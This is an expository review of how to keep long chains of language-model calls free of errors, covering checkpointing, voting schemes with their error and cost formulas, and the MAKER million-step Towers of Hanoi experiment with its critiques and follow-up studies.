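The model's errors also didn't fit the formula's assumptions, since some numbers in the chains were much harder for it than others. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the error rate at every step stays within known limits, even after a rollback, the expected amount of work still lies between the values of *T*(*k*) for the lowest and highest rates. But if the model makes the same mistake every time it reaches a certain state, the error rate there is 100%, and the agent will keep rolling back without ever getting past it.

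### Durable execution

In current agent software, checkpoints mostly protect against crashes and lost connections. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. During that time its process may restart, or messages may get lost or arrive twice. With durable execution, the software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again from the beginning, but it rebuilds its state from the recorded results instead of repeating the completed steps.

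*Safe to Resume?* (2026) compares two toolkits that differ in what they save and what they repeat after an interruption. LangGraph runs an agent in rounds and can save the state after each one, often in an ordinary database. When it resumes from a checkpoint, it repeats every model call and tool call made after that checkpoint. CrewAI keeps a list of completed tasks with their outputs and doesn't run those tasks again. Both toolkits use conventional storage, which is reliable enough to meet the requirement in Çapuni and Gács's theorem that stored data should not decay while the machine is working elsewhere.

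Restoring a saved state doesn't undo what the agent has already done in the world. If the ordering agent crashes after sending an order but before recording it, it will send the order again when it restarts. Conventional software can repeat the request exactly, so that the supplier's system recognises the duplicate. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that such safeguards assume a deterministic program. A language model may word the second request differently, and the supplier may then treat it as a new order.

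Rollback also has to restore the agent's context and its environment together. If it restores only the files, the context will still describe changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both and keeps a record of earlier attempts, so that after a rollback the agent can try something else instead of repeating the same mistake indefinitely.

### When the saved state is wrong

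A durable record shows that a step finished and what it returned, but not whether the result was right. Prakash warns that "durable is not the same as correct". If the ordering agent misreads a quote and chooses the wrong supplier, the software will restore that choice after every crash. In the "Alex Turner" example, restoring a checkpoint saved while the agent was waiting for its reply would only have returned it to the same hopeless wait. A saved state can also become wrong later, such as when the supplier raises its price after the agent has placed the order.

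Designers of large scientific computations have the same problem with silent errors, which corrupt data without causing a crash. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) notes that recovery may be impossible if the last checkpoint already contains the error. One proposed remedy was to keep several checkpoints and go back to one from before the error. But when a program detects an error, there is usually no way to tell when it occurred, and so which checkpoints are safe to use, unless the program verified them when it saved them.

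Checkpoints therefore reduce the work needed to repair detected failures, but they don't protect against silent errors. Suppose the verifier in the million-step chain above checks every 31 steps and catches 99% of the segments that contain an error. About ten bad segments would still get through, and the chance of finishing with none would be about 1 in 25,000.

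## When does voting keep a chain of model calls free of errors?

A controller that saves its work must catch wrong answers before it saves them, and voting can do this without a verifier. The controller sends the same step to the model several times and accepts an answer when enough of the calls agree on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves. Under this rule, the controller keeps sampling until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. The *k* required depends on how often the model is right at each step and, much more weakly, on the length of the chain.

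### A race between two answers

Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability *p* and one particular wrong answer with probability 1 − *p*, and that repeated calls on the same step are independent. Each vote moves the right answer's lead up or down by one, and voting ends when the lead reaches *k* or −*k*. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players start with *k* coins each, the loser of each round gives the winner a coin, and play stops when one player has none left.

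The chance of each outcome follows from a symmetry. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning. It contains *a* wrong votes and *a* + *k* right ones, for some number *a*, so its probability is *p*^(*a* + *k*) (1 − *p*)^*a*. Now swap every vote. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*a* (1 − *p*)^(*a* + *k*). The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, and this ratio doesn't depend on *a*. Since every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image, and voting is certain to end eventually, the odds in favour of the right answer are (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to 1. It therefore wins with probability

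1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

Requiring a lead to win greatly amplifies a modest advantage. In a version of a problem that Blaise Pascal posed in 1656, one player scores a point when three dice total 11, the other scores when they total 14, and the first to lead by 12 points wins. The player who scores on 11 takes about 64% of the points but wins 99.9% of the games.

A step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls, because the right answer's lead grows by 2*p* − 1 per call on average and almost always ends at *k*.

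If *p* is the same at every step, the odds that the winning answer is correct depend only on the final margin, so a 10–7 result is exactly as trustworthy as 3–0. If *p* varies, a close vote is a sign that the step is one of the harder ones, so 10–7 is less trustworthy than 3–0.

### From one step to a million

A chain of *n* steps is free of errors if the right answer wins every vote, which happens with probability

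(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*n*).

Setting this equal to a target *t* and solving for *k* gives

*k* = ln(*t*^(−1/*n*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*),

rounded up to a whole number. For a long chain, *t*^(−1/*n*) − 1 is very nearly ln(1/*t*)/*n*, so before rounding

*k* ≈ ln(*n*/ln(1/*t*)) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The required margin *k* grows as the logarithm of the number of steps *n*. Each step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls, so the whole chain takes about *nk*/(2*p* − 1), which is of order *n* log *n*.

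The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For a 95% chance of getting every move right, the vote on each move can be wrong at most about once in 20 million times. The formulas then give the following requirements.

| Chance that one call is right | Required lead *k* | Average calls per step | Calls for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
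| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 | 220 million |
| 0.51 | 421 | 21,000 | 22 billion |

Because *k* must be a whole number, the chance of success can be well above the target. At *p* = 0.999, a lead of two votes would give only a 35% chance of finishing without an error, while a lead of three gives 99.9%.

The required lead grows slowly with the length of the chain. For a chain a thousand times as long, about a billion steps, it rises from 3 to 4 at *p* = 0.999, from 8 to 11 at *p* = 0.9, and from 42 to 59 at *p* = 0.6. The time per step need not grow as much as the lead, because the controller can send most of the calls for one step at once.

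The quality of the model matters far more. In the table, a model that is right 60% of the time needs 21 times as many calls as one that is right 90% of the time. The paper understates this difference when it advises designers to choose the model with the lowest *c*/*p*, where *c* is the price of a call. By that measure, the two models are equally good if the weaker one's calls cost a third less. It is better to compare *ck*/(2*p* − 1), which includes the missing factors from the paper's own cost formula.

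First-to-ahead-by-*k* voting also needs fewer calls than a majority vote of fixed size. At *p* = 0.9, a majority vote would need 29 calls per step to match the error rate that the puzzle requires. Stopping once 15 calls agreed would lower the average to about 17, but first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting needs an average of 10. It saves calls on easy steps, where the first few votes usually agree and the controller can move on. The rule is a form of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a classical method for deciding between two hypotheses with as few samples as possible.

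These calculations multiply the success probabilities of separate steps, but they don't need errors at different steps to be independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) instead uses the fact that if each of *n* steps fails with probability at most *d*/*n*, the whole chain fails with probability at most *d*, however the failures are related. The bound also covers tasks that branch into a tree of subtasks, with *n* as the number of subtasks.

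### More than two possible answers

A model can usually give many different wrong answers. No simple formula gives the exact result of a race between many answers, so *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, treat each rival separately instead. Let the right answer have probability *p*₁ and a particular wrong answer probability *p*ⱼ. If the controller ignores all other votes, these two are in a two-way race in which the right answer takes a share *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*ⱼ) of the votes. The wrong answer can win the whole vote only if at some point it leads the right answer by *k*. When *p*₁ is larger than *p*ⱼ, the chance that this ever happens is (*p*ⱼ/*p*₁)^*k*. Adding up the rivals, the chance of accepting any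 wrong answer is at most

the sum, over all wrong answers *j*, of (*p*ⱼ/*p*₁)^*k*.

Every term shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, provided that the right answer is more likely than each of the others, even if its probability is below one half. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. A lead of 18 votes is then enough for a 95% chance of completing the million-step chain. Each step then takes at least 90 calls on average.

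An average accuracy above one half, however, does not guarantee that voting will prevent errors. Suppose a chain has a million steps, and the model is right 99.9% of the time at every step but one. At that step, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The average accuracy is still 99.9%. If the controller requires a lead of three votes, it gets the bad step right 23% of the time. If it requires a lead of eight, it gets the step right less than 4% of the time. More voting makes the error more likely because sampling finds the model's most common answer, and the votes contain no evidence of whether that answer is correct.

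Voting therefore works when the right answer has a plurality at every step, by a margin that doesn't shrink towards zero along the chain. A confusing prompt that leads most of the calls at one step to the same wrong answer breaks this condition, even if the calls are independent draws.

Steps that barely meet the condition can still determine how many calls the whole chain needs. If 100 of the million steps have *p* = 0.6 and the rest have *p* = 0.999, a lead of three leaves about 23 errors, nearly all of them at the hard steps. A 95% chance of finishing without an error requires a lead of 19. If the controller can't identify the hard steps in advance, it has to use that lead at every step, which raises the total from 3.2 million calls to about 20 million.

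A designer who uses a fixed lead relies on a measurement of *p* that must hold even at the worst steps. Jain and colleagues studied a stopping rule that does not need this measurement. The rule uses only the two leading answers and starts by treating every possible split of the vote between them as equally likely. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each vote, and stops when the probability density at an even split falls to the permitted error rate divided by the number of rivals. The required lead therefore grows when the vote is close.

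This guarantee requires many extra votes on easy steps. With two possible answers and the error rate that the million-step chain requires, the rule can't stop before 30 unanimous votes, while a designer who knows that *p* is 0.999 can stop after three. At a step with *p* = 0.6, the rule takes roughly 1,000 votes, compared with 210 for a designer who knows *p*. Like simpler rules, it will also accept a wrong answer with high confidence if that answer has the plurality.

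### Why sampling alone needs the logarithm

A cleverer way of combining samples could reduce these numbers, but it can't remove the logarithm. Zhao and colleagues prove this with a lower bound. Let *n* be the number of steps, *g* the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one, and *d* the highest acceptable probability that the chain fails. For *g* up to 1/2 and *d* up to 1/4, there are tasks on which any method based on sampling alone needs an average of at least

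(*n*/4*g*²) ln(*n*/8*d*)

model calls. This is of order *n* *g*^(−2) log(*n*/*d*), and plurality voting achieves the same order if the number of possible wrong answers at each step is limited.

The hard task is a walk down a binary tree with *n* levels. At every fork, a hidden coin toss has decided which branch is right. A model call names the right branch with probability ½ + *g*/2 and the wrong one otherwise. The method may take any number of samples at a fork and combine them in any way, but must then commit to a branch. A wrong branch looks exactly like a right one, and its forks have hidden tosses of their own, so nothing later reveals a wrong turn.

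The proof first bounds the chance of choosing the wrong branch at a fork. The two possibilities produce such similar samples that, with *m* samples on average, any method errs with probability at least ¼ exp(−3*g*²*m*). More samples can shrink this chance exponentially but never to zero. For the whole walk to succeed with probability 1 − *d*, the chances of error at the *n* forks must add up to no more than about 2*d*. Spreading the samples evenly meets that limit with the fewest samples, so each fork needs an error rate of order *d*/*n*, which takes a number of samples proportional to ln(*n*/*d*)/*g*². Parity needs extra gates in a noisy circuit for much the same reason.

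At *p* = 0.6, where *g* = 0.2, the lower bound for the million-step chain is about 92 calls per step. First-to-ahead-by-42 voting averages 210, so no rule that relies on sampling could cut the number of calls on this task by much more than half.

The bound applies only if the method gets no information about correctness. With a perfect verifier, the number of calls per step is constant, as in the checkpoint calculation. The bound also excludes methods that return to an earlier step and change it. These methods would gain nothing on the tree, because nothing after a wrong turn shows that it was wrong. In many real tasks, later evidence does reveal a mistake, such as a program that won't compile, and a method that uses this evidence might need fewer calls than the bound suggests.

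### Several steps in one call

All the figures so far are for calls that perform one step each. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* also calculates that if each call performs a block of *m* steps, the cost grows exponentially with *m*. It concludes that very long tasks are infeasible without extreme decomposition.

In its calculation, the controller compares whole blocks, and two blocks count as the same answer only if all *m* steps match. A call then produces a fully correct block with probability *p*^*m*. The strongest rival is a block with one particular wrong step, with probability (1 − *p*)*p*^(*m* − 1). Their ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*), just as for single steps, so the required lead is about the same. But only a fraction *p*^(*m* − 1) of the calls produce either block, and the rest are wasted. The cost per step, measured in the work of generating one step, becomes

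*k*/(*p*^(*m* − 1) (2*p* − 1)).

At *p* = 0.99 this is 4.1 for blocks of one step, 4.5 for ten steps, 8.3 for a hundred and about 70,000 for a thousand. The exponential therefore has little effect until a block is more likely than not to contain an error.

Even then, the exponential growth comes from the matching rule. A controller could avoid it with long calls by comparing the blocks one step at a time. It would vote on the first step of every block and discard the blocks that disagree with the winner, since their later steps start from a different state. It would then vote on the second step with the remaining blocks, and continue until too few were left to give the required lead. New blocks would start from the last agreed state. At an error rate of 1%, about half the blocks are still correct after 69 steps, so a batch of about 2*k* blocks would advance the chain by roughly 69 steps.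 With blocks of a thousand steps, the controller would waste most of each block, but the work per step would be on the order of 100 units instead of 70,000. Once blocks are long enough that errors are likely, the work per step would grow in proportion to block length.

The calculation also assumes that the model is equally accurate in long and short calls. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. When it solved a whole chain in one call, it got all 16 answers right in 64 of the 70 chains. With one problem per call, the full history in every prompt and no verifier, it got 65 chains entirely right. When each prompt instead contained only the earlier result needed, and a model verifier checked the answers, it got all 70 chains entirely right. Because this last arrangement added a verifier, its advantage over the single call can't be attributed to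 small steps alone.

A success rate of 64 in 70 is high enough for voting on whole chains. If that rate held for every block of 16 problems and votes were independent, a lead of six votes would give a 95% chance of solving about a million problems in a row. The controller would make about 7.2 calls per block, or fewer than one for every two problems. Voting on single problems with the same underlying accuracy would generate less text in total but need about four calls per problem, nine times as many. The best block size therefore depends on the model and on how a provider charges for calls, and it can be longer than one step.

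### The perfect controller

When there are two possible answers, voting works whenever *p* is above one half. Aksu describes this as the problem-solving counterpart of the threshold theorems for noisy circuits and quantum computers.

Model calls may be wrong 49% of the time, while von Neumann's first construction could tolerate gates that fail 0.73% of the time. This threshold is much more lenient than von Neumann's because only the model calls are unreliable. The calculation assumes that the controller, which counts the votes, stores the winner and writes the next prompt, never makes a mistake. Perfect wires have the same effect in Moore and Shannon's relay networks, whereas von Neumann's voting gates fail as often as his other gates.

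To see how much depends on this assumption, suppose the aggregator, the part of the controller that picks the winner, errs with probability *v* at each step. The chance of finishing *n* steps without an error is then

(1 − *v*)^*n* × (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*n*).

Increasing *k* brings the second factor close to 1 but leaves the first unchanged. An error-free run therefore lasts about 1/*v* steps on average, even if every vote has the right winner. A 95% chance of completing the million-step chain requires *v* to be below one in 20 million.

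Ordinary software can meet that requirement when it only has to compare and count short strings, because computer hardware so rarely makes a random error. A bug, however, will cause the same mistake every time the same situation arises. If the controller misreads the answer from a single call, it spoils only one vote, and the other votes can correct this just as they can correct a model error. Putting the wrong state into the prompt is more serious because it misleads every call at once.

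Voting assumes that the system can tell reliably which answers match. That assumption becomes doubtful when answers are too varied for exact comparison, since two paragraphs, plans or programs can be equivalent without sharing a line. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* suggests that a language model could decide which answers mean the same thing, but leaves "possible failures of the matching process" to future work. Such failures could undo most of the benefit of voting. If the matching model lets a wrong answer win the vote once in a thousand steps, the average error-free run is about 1,000 steps long, which is no better than a model with a *p* = 0.999 chance of getting each step right would achieve without voting.

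Matching errors can also change which answer wins. Suppose 60% of calls give the right answer, split evenly among three wordings, and the other 40% give one wrong answer in the same words. If the matcher treats the three wordings as different answers, the wrong answer has a clear plurality. If the matcher groups right answers with wrong ones, the controller may pick a wrong member of the winning group.

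A designer could triplicate the aggregator, as Lyons and Vanderkulk did with their voters. But if every part that combines results is a fallible model call, the designer faces the same problem as von Neumann, and each call's error rate must be far below one half.

### Runs without an end

For a chain of known length, a designer can choose one value of *k* and use it throughout. An agent that monitors a power grid or runs a warehouse may have no last step. With any fixed *k*, each vote has the same small chance of going wrong, so an error is certain to occur eventually. The average time until it does is

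1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*

steps. At *p* = 0.999 that is about a billion steps for a lead of three and about a trillion for a lead of four. For most purposes a slightly larger fixed lead would be enough, but it would still only postpone the failure.

A lead that grows with time can do better. The method is to divide the total failure allowance *d* among infinitely many steps, so that the shares get smaller but never run out. Jain and colleagues describe the same device for a single decision with no limit on the number of samples. One convenient choice is to allow step *i* to fail with probability

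*d*/(*i*(*i* + 1)).

Because 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) equals 1/*i* − 1/(*i* + 1), the shares for steps 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to exactly *d*. The controller meets them by requiring a lead of

*k*ᵢ = ln(*i*(*i* + 1)/*d*) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

rounded up. With *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.05, it needs a lead of 2 votes at the first step, 14 at the millionth and 21 at the billionth. The chance that it ever accepts a wrong answer, over an endless run, is then at most 5%. The extra cost of not knowing when the run will end is moderate, since a lead of 8 throughout would have been enough for a chain that stopped after a million steps.

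The lead can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the step number, but only if the constant factor is large enough. If the lead at step *i* is *b* ln *i*/ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for some constant *b*, the chance of an error at that step is about *i*^(−*b*). These chances have a finite sum only if *b* is greater than 1. If *b* is 1 or less, the sum is infinite, and if errors at different steps are independent, one is certain to occur eventually even though the lead keeps growing.

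An endless run also makes the other requirements stricter. The right answer must keep its plurality at every step the agent will meet, including in situations nobody foresaw when measuring *p*. The controller's error rate *v* must also fall from step to step, fast enough that its chances of failure add up to a small finite total. If *v* stays constant, the run still ends after about 1/*v* steps on average, however many votes the controller collects.

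## What did the million-step experiment show?

The million-step test of first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. Each move is easy, so the puzzle tests whether a player can carry out a simple procedure for a long time. The test became well known in 2025 because language models failed it.

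### The Apple study and its critics

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked models to write out the complete list of moves in a single answer. They focused on reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer. Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size and could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but its accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the token limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no difference.

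In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment mostly written by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) replied that the models were cutting long answers short on purpose. One had printed "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct. Lawsen also pointed out that some instances of River Crossing, another puzzle in the study, have no solution.

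Shojaee and colleagues at Apple removed those instances, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks, and kept their conclusion. They report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. This is their best evidence, because a limit on output length does not explain errors that early.

The two findings are compatible. The models could program the algorithm but could not carry it out move by move for long. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this reading. In its test, models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly relabelled disks, so a memorised solution was useless. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, much as it would if small random errors accumulated.

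Newer models do better. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini working alone solved 73% of a set of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size.

### One step of MAKER

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin avoided long answers by asking for one move per call. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes their system, MAKER.

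Each microagent is a model call that handles one move and receives only the information it needs for that move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a two-sentence strategy. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest, the model should move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1. Following this strategy solves the puzzle for any even number of disks.

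The model reasons briefly, then gives its move and the resulting position. At step 950,202, for example, the previous step had moved disk 2, and disk 1 was on peg 0. The model moved disk 1 to peg 1, rewrote the lists of disks on the three pegs and finished within 256 tokens.

The controller then discards any answer that shows signs of trouble, meaning it exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and makes a new call. The team calls this red-flagging. The remaining answers go to a vote, which an answer wins once it leads by three. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. The winning position goes into the next prompt.

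At least three calls to the model run in parallel at each step. The first uses temperature zero, so the model always picks its most probable next token. The others use a temperature of 0.1, which allows a little randomness.

### Choosing the model in advance

Making more than three million calls is expensive, so the team first estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of steps. This was easy because the strategy determines the right move at every step, and the team could generate the correct starting positions without playing the game.

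The per-step error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Small models without long reasoning were roughly as accurate as more advanced ones. Taking into account price, answer length and the number of votes required, gpt-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest proprietary model overall, although OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token. The open model gpt-oss-20B was cheaper still, but the service that hosted it was less reliable, so the team used gpt-4.1-mini.

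According to the voting formulas, a lead of three votes gives at least a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle if the error rate is no higher than about 1 in 270. GPT-4.1-mini made an error in about one in a thousand answers of normal length. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more in total even if it had made no errors and needed only one call per step.

### The result

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. At an error rate of one in a thousand, about a thousand of the first answers would have been wrong, and voting had to correct them. Voting usually finished quickly. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds, and nearly all the cost came from the first three calls per step. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes would also have solved the puzzle.

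Decomposition accounts for only a small part of the improvement over the Apple study. With one call per move and no voting, the product rule gives a 60% chance of solving nine disks and a 36% chance of solving ten, which is a little beyond the seven or eight at which the reasoning models began to collapse. With voting, the system solved twenty. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

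### Step 10,241

One step needed 18 votes, far more than any other. Disk 1 had just moved to peg 0, disk 13 was alone on peg 1, and peg 2 held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In many of the calls, the model instead read the list for peg 2 from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it.

These calls all made the same illegal move but wrote down two different results. Some put disk 13 at the start of the list for peg 2, and others put it at the end. The controller compared positions as well as moves, so it treated these results as separate answers, which split the wrong votes.

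The split mattered because the vote would still have been undecided if the controller had compared only the moves. With three candidates and a winning lead of exactly three after 18 votes, the right answer must have had eight, nine or ten votes. That left eight to ten for the wrong move, so the right move was at most two votes ahead.

The team later drew more samples, and the right answer kept pulling ahead, so it did have a plurality. But with vote shares like those in the first 18 votes, stopping at a lead of three votes would select a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. This estimate is crude because it rests on so few votes. If it is roughly right, the chance of solving the whole puzzle was closer to three in four than to the 99.9% that the formulas give for a uniform error rate of one in a thousand, almost entirely because of a single step.

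### Errors that coincide

Step 10,241 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes should both have been wrong at only one or two of the million steps. They were both wrong much more often, especially when the team allowed long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones.

An earlier check had given no hint of this. The team had run gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found none at which both runs went wrong. But the check was too small to reveal much about a million steps. With independent errors at a rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of coincidences was 0.01, so the check would almost certainly have found none. If one step in 10,000 had misled the model every time, the check would still have had a 37% chance of missing all such steps, and the full puzzle would have contained about a hundred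 of them. Finding no coincidences in 10,000 steps rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 3 in 10,000. The puzzle could therefore still have contained more than 300 bad steps, any one of which can make the whole run fail.

The check does show that most of the model's errors were not systematic, because each run probably contained about ten errors and none of them recurred in the other run. This means voting will remove most errors, but it doesn't show that voting will remove all of them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one step in a million is bad, a designer would have to test about three million randomly chosen steps without finding a bad one, which is more steps than the puzzle contains.

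### What red-flagging does

The team studied the effect of red-flagging by allowing the first two answers at each step up to 2,048 tokens, then working out which answers stricter limits would have discarded. Accuracy dropped sharply, to around 90%, for answers longer than about 700 tokens. So most of the long answers that MAKER discards are right, but they are wrong about a hundred times as often as short ones.

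At step 539,011, for instance, the model failed to account for disk 2 being underneath disk 1. It therefore found three legal moves when, under the strategy, there should have been only one. It rechecked the position repeatedly, at one point writing "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think", until it ran out of tokens.

If the rules keep a share *v* of the answers, discarding the rest raises the number of calls by a factor of 1/*v*. Stricter rules can still save money if they make the remaining answers accurate enough to lower the required lead. Lowering the lead from four to three, for example, would reduce the total number of calls as long as the rules discarded less than a quarter of all answers. In this experiment, long answers were so rare that removing them did not change the required lead. The main benefit was a drop in the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.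 A confusing position tends to cause errors in several calls, and red-flagging removes some of those answers before they are counted as votes for the same mistake.

The format check was also a partial verifier. The parser, the code that extracts the answer from the model's text, required each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once in the new position, so it rejected any answer in which the model had lost or duplicated a disk while copying the lists. It did not check whether the move was legal or produced the new position. Both wrong answers at step 10,241 contained all 20 disks and passed. A few more lines of code would have rejected them, but enforcing more of the rules in the parser would have made the experiment less of a test of voting.

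### Objections to the experiment

People did much of the intellectual work in advance by supplying the strategy and deciding that one move was one step. The team replies that it wanted to measure execution separately from insight, because otherwise nobody can tell which of the two has failed. It adds that models most often suggest this same strategy when they receive none. That is a good defence of the experimental design, but it also means that the result provides no evidence about tasks in which finding the steps is the hard part.

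Kar and Kumar (2025) argue in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks* that it is unrealistic to assume known step boundaries in real workflows, and they criticise the cost of repeated sampling. They instead spread a Hanoi puzzle over a grid of 4,096 small agents, send uncertain cases to a larger model and gradually activate more of the grid as the agents succeed. Each move has its own cell in the grid, which limits the puzzle to 12 disks, so the design can't test whether the approach would work over a million steps.

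Another objection is that a short program solves the puzzle in seconds. Meyerson's team agrees but says the puzzle is only a test bed, useful because its right answers are known. The objection is stronger against the claim that MAKER demonstrates a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that it solved a problem no single agent could. Lawsen's test suggests that one model could solve the puzzle easily by writing a program, so the advantage exists only if the models have to make every move themselves.

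The puzzle also suits decomposition unusually well because three short lists and the previous move contain everything the next call needs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) analyses tasks where this isn't so. In the paper's model, splitting a task helps by keeping each agent's context short, but every handoff risks losing information. Splitting therefore reduces errors overall only if it prevents more errors than the handoffs cause.

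They tested this on a ledger that an agent had to reconcile one transaction at a time. They predicted from separate measurements of the two effects that agents handling five transactions each would start to beat a single agent at about ten transactions. The divided system won at all three lengths they ran (20, 50 and 100 transactions), with success rates within nine percentage points of the forecast. However, even rare handoff losses become serious over a million steps. If the notes passed between agents omitted an essential fact once in 10,000 handoffs, that would happen about a hundred times. Voting at the next step would not help, because every call would read the same incomplete note.

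Finally, the experiment was run only once. A single success is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. We can conclude from a million correct votes, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one vote in 350,000 goes wrong, but the theory predicts one in a billion for a model that errs once in a thousand calls. The run confirms that voting can remove about a thousand errors in a row, but not that it achieves the much smaller error rates on which claims about still longer tasks depend.

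The team also considered whether the test was too strict, since many real tasks tolerate a few errors. They argued that allowing no errors forces researchers to find problems that appear only in long runs. A benchmark of a few thousand steps, for example, would probably have missed the problem at step 10,241.

### Letting the system choose the steps

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the system had to work out for itself how to break down the problem. The task was to multiply two numbers of five or six digits each, which is hard for language models without tools. The system used some gpt-4.1-mini calls to propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the answers, and other calls to vote on the proposals. It then split each part in the same way, down to a fixed depth of five. Further calls solved the smallest problems, and the system voted again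 on the solutions and on each combined result.

For these votes, the system generated several candidates and used other model calls to choose among them until one had *k* votes, whereas the controller in the Hanoi run counted identical answers. This allows voting on decompositions that can't be compared word for word, but the result depends on how well the model judges them.

Accuracy rose with *k*. The system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones at the highest settings. These results are encouraging, but a tree of this depth has at most 64 smallest problems, so the experiment is far short of a million steps. Multiplication also has well-known decompositions that the model will have seen in training. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), which announced the Hanoi result, lists planning and idea generation as the next targets.

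### The same method on other tasks

Exact matching works poorly when correct answers can take many forms. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points on a set of programming problems and by half a point on a test of function calls.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports the closest test of MAKER's method on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, *n* red and *n* blue checkers face each other in a single row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, each call made one move and wrote the new position, and an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted. The table gives the share of puzzles solved by this method and by LEAD, the paper's alternative.

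| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One-step calls with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Voting worked for a million moves of the Hanoi puzzle but failed within 200 moves of another puzzle. GPT-5.2 solved almost every instance of that second puzzle at size 16 and none at size 15, so length does not explain the failure. The models almost never erred on most steps, but on a few hard ones they were wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. In the Hanoi puzzle with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step.

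LEAD handles the hard steps with longer calls. If one-step answers disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The controller then takes a vote among these longer answers' predictions for the disputed move. At GPT-5.2's hardest step in the size-15 puzzle, the model was right half the time when that step came first in its answer, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The smallest possible step is therefore not always the most reliable. LEAD used four to six times as many tokens as one-step voting at most sizes, and 21 times as many for GPT-5.2 at size 17.

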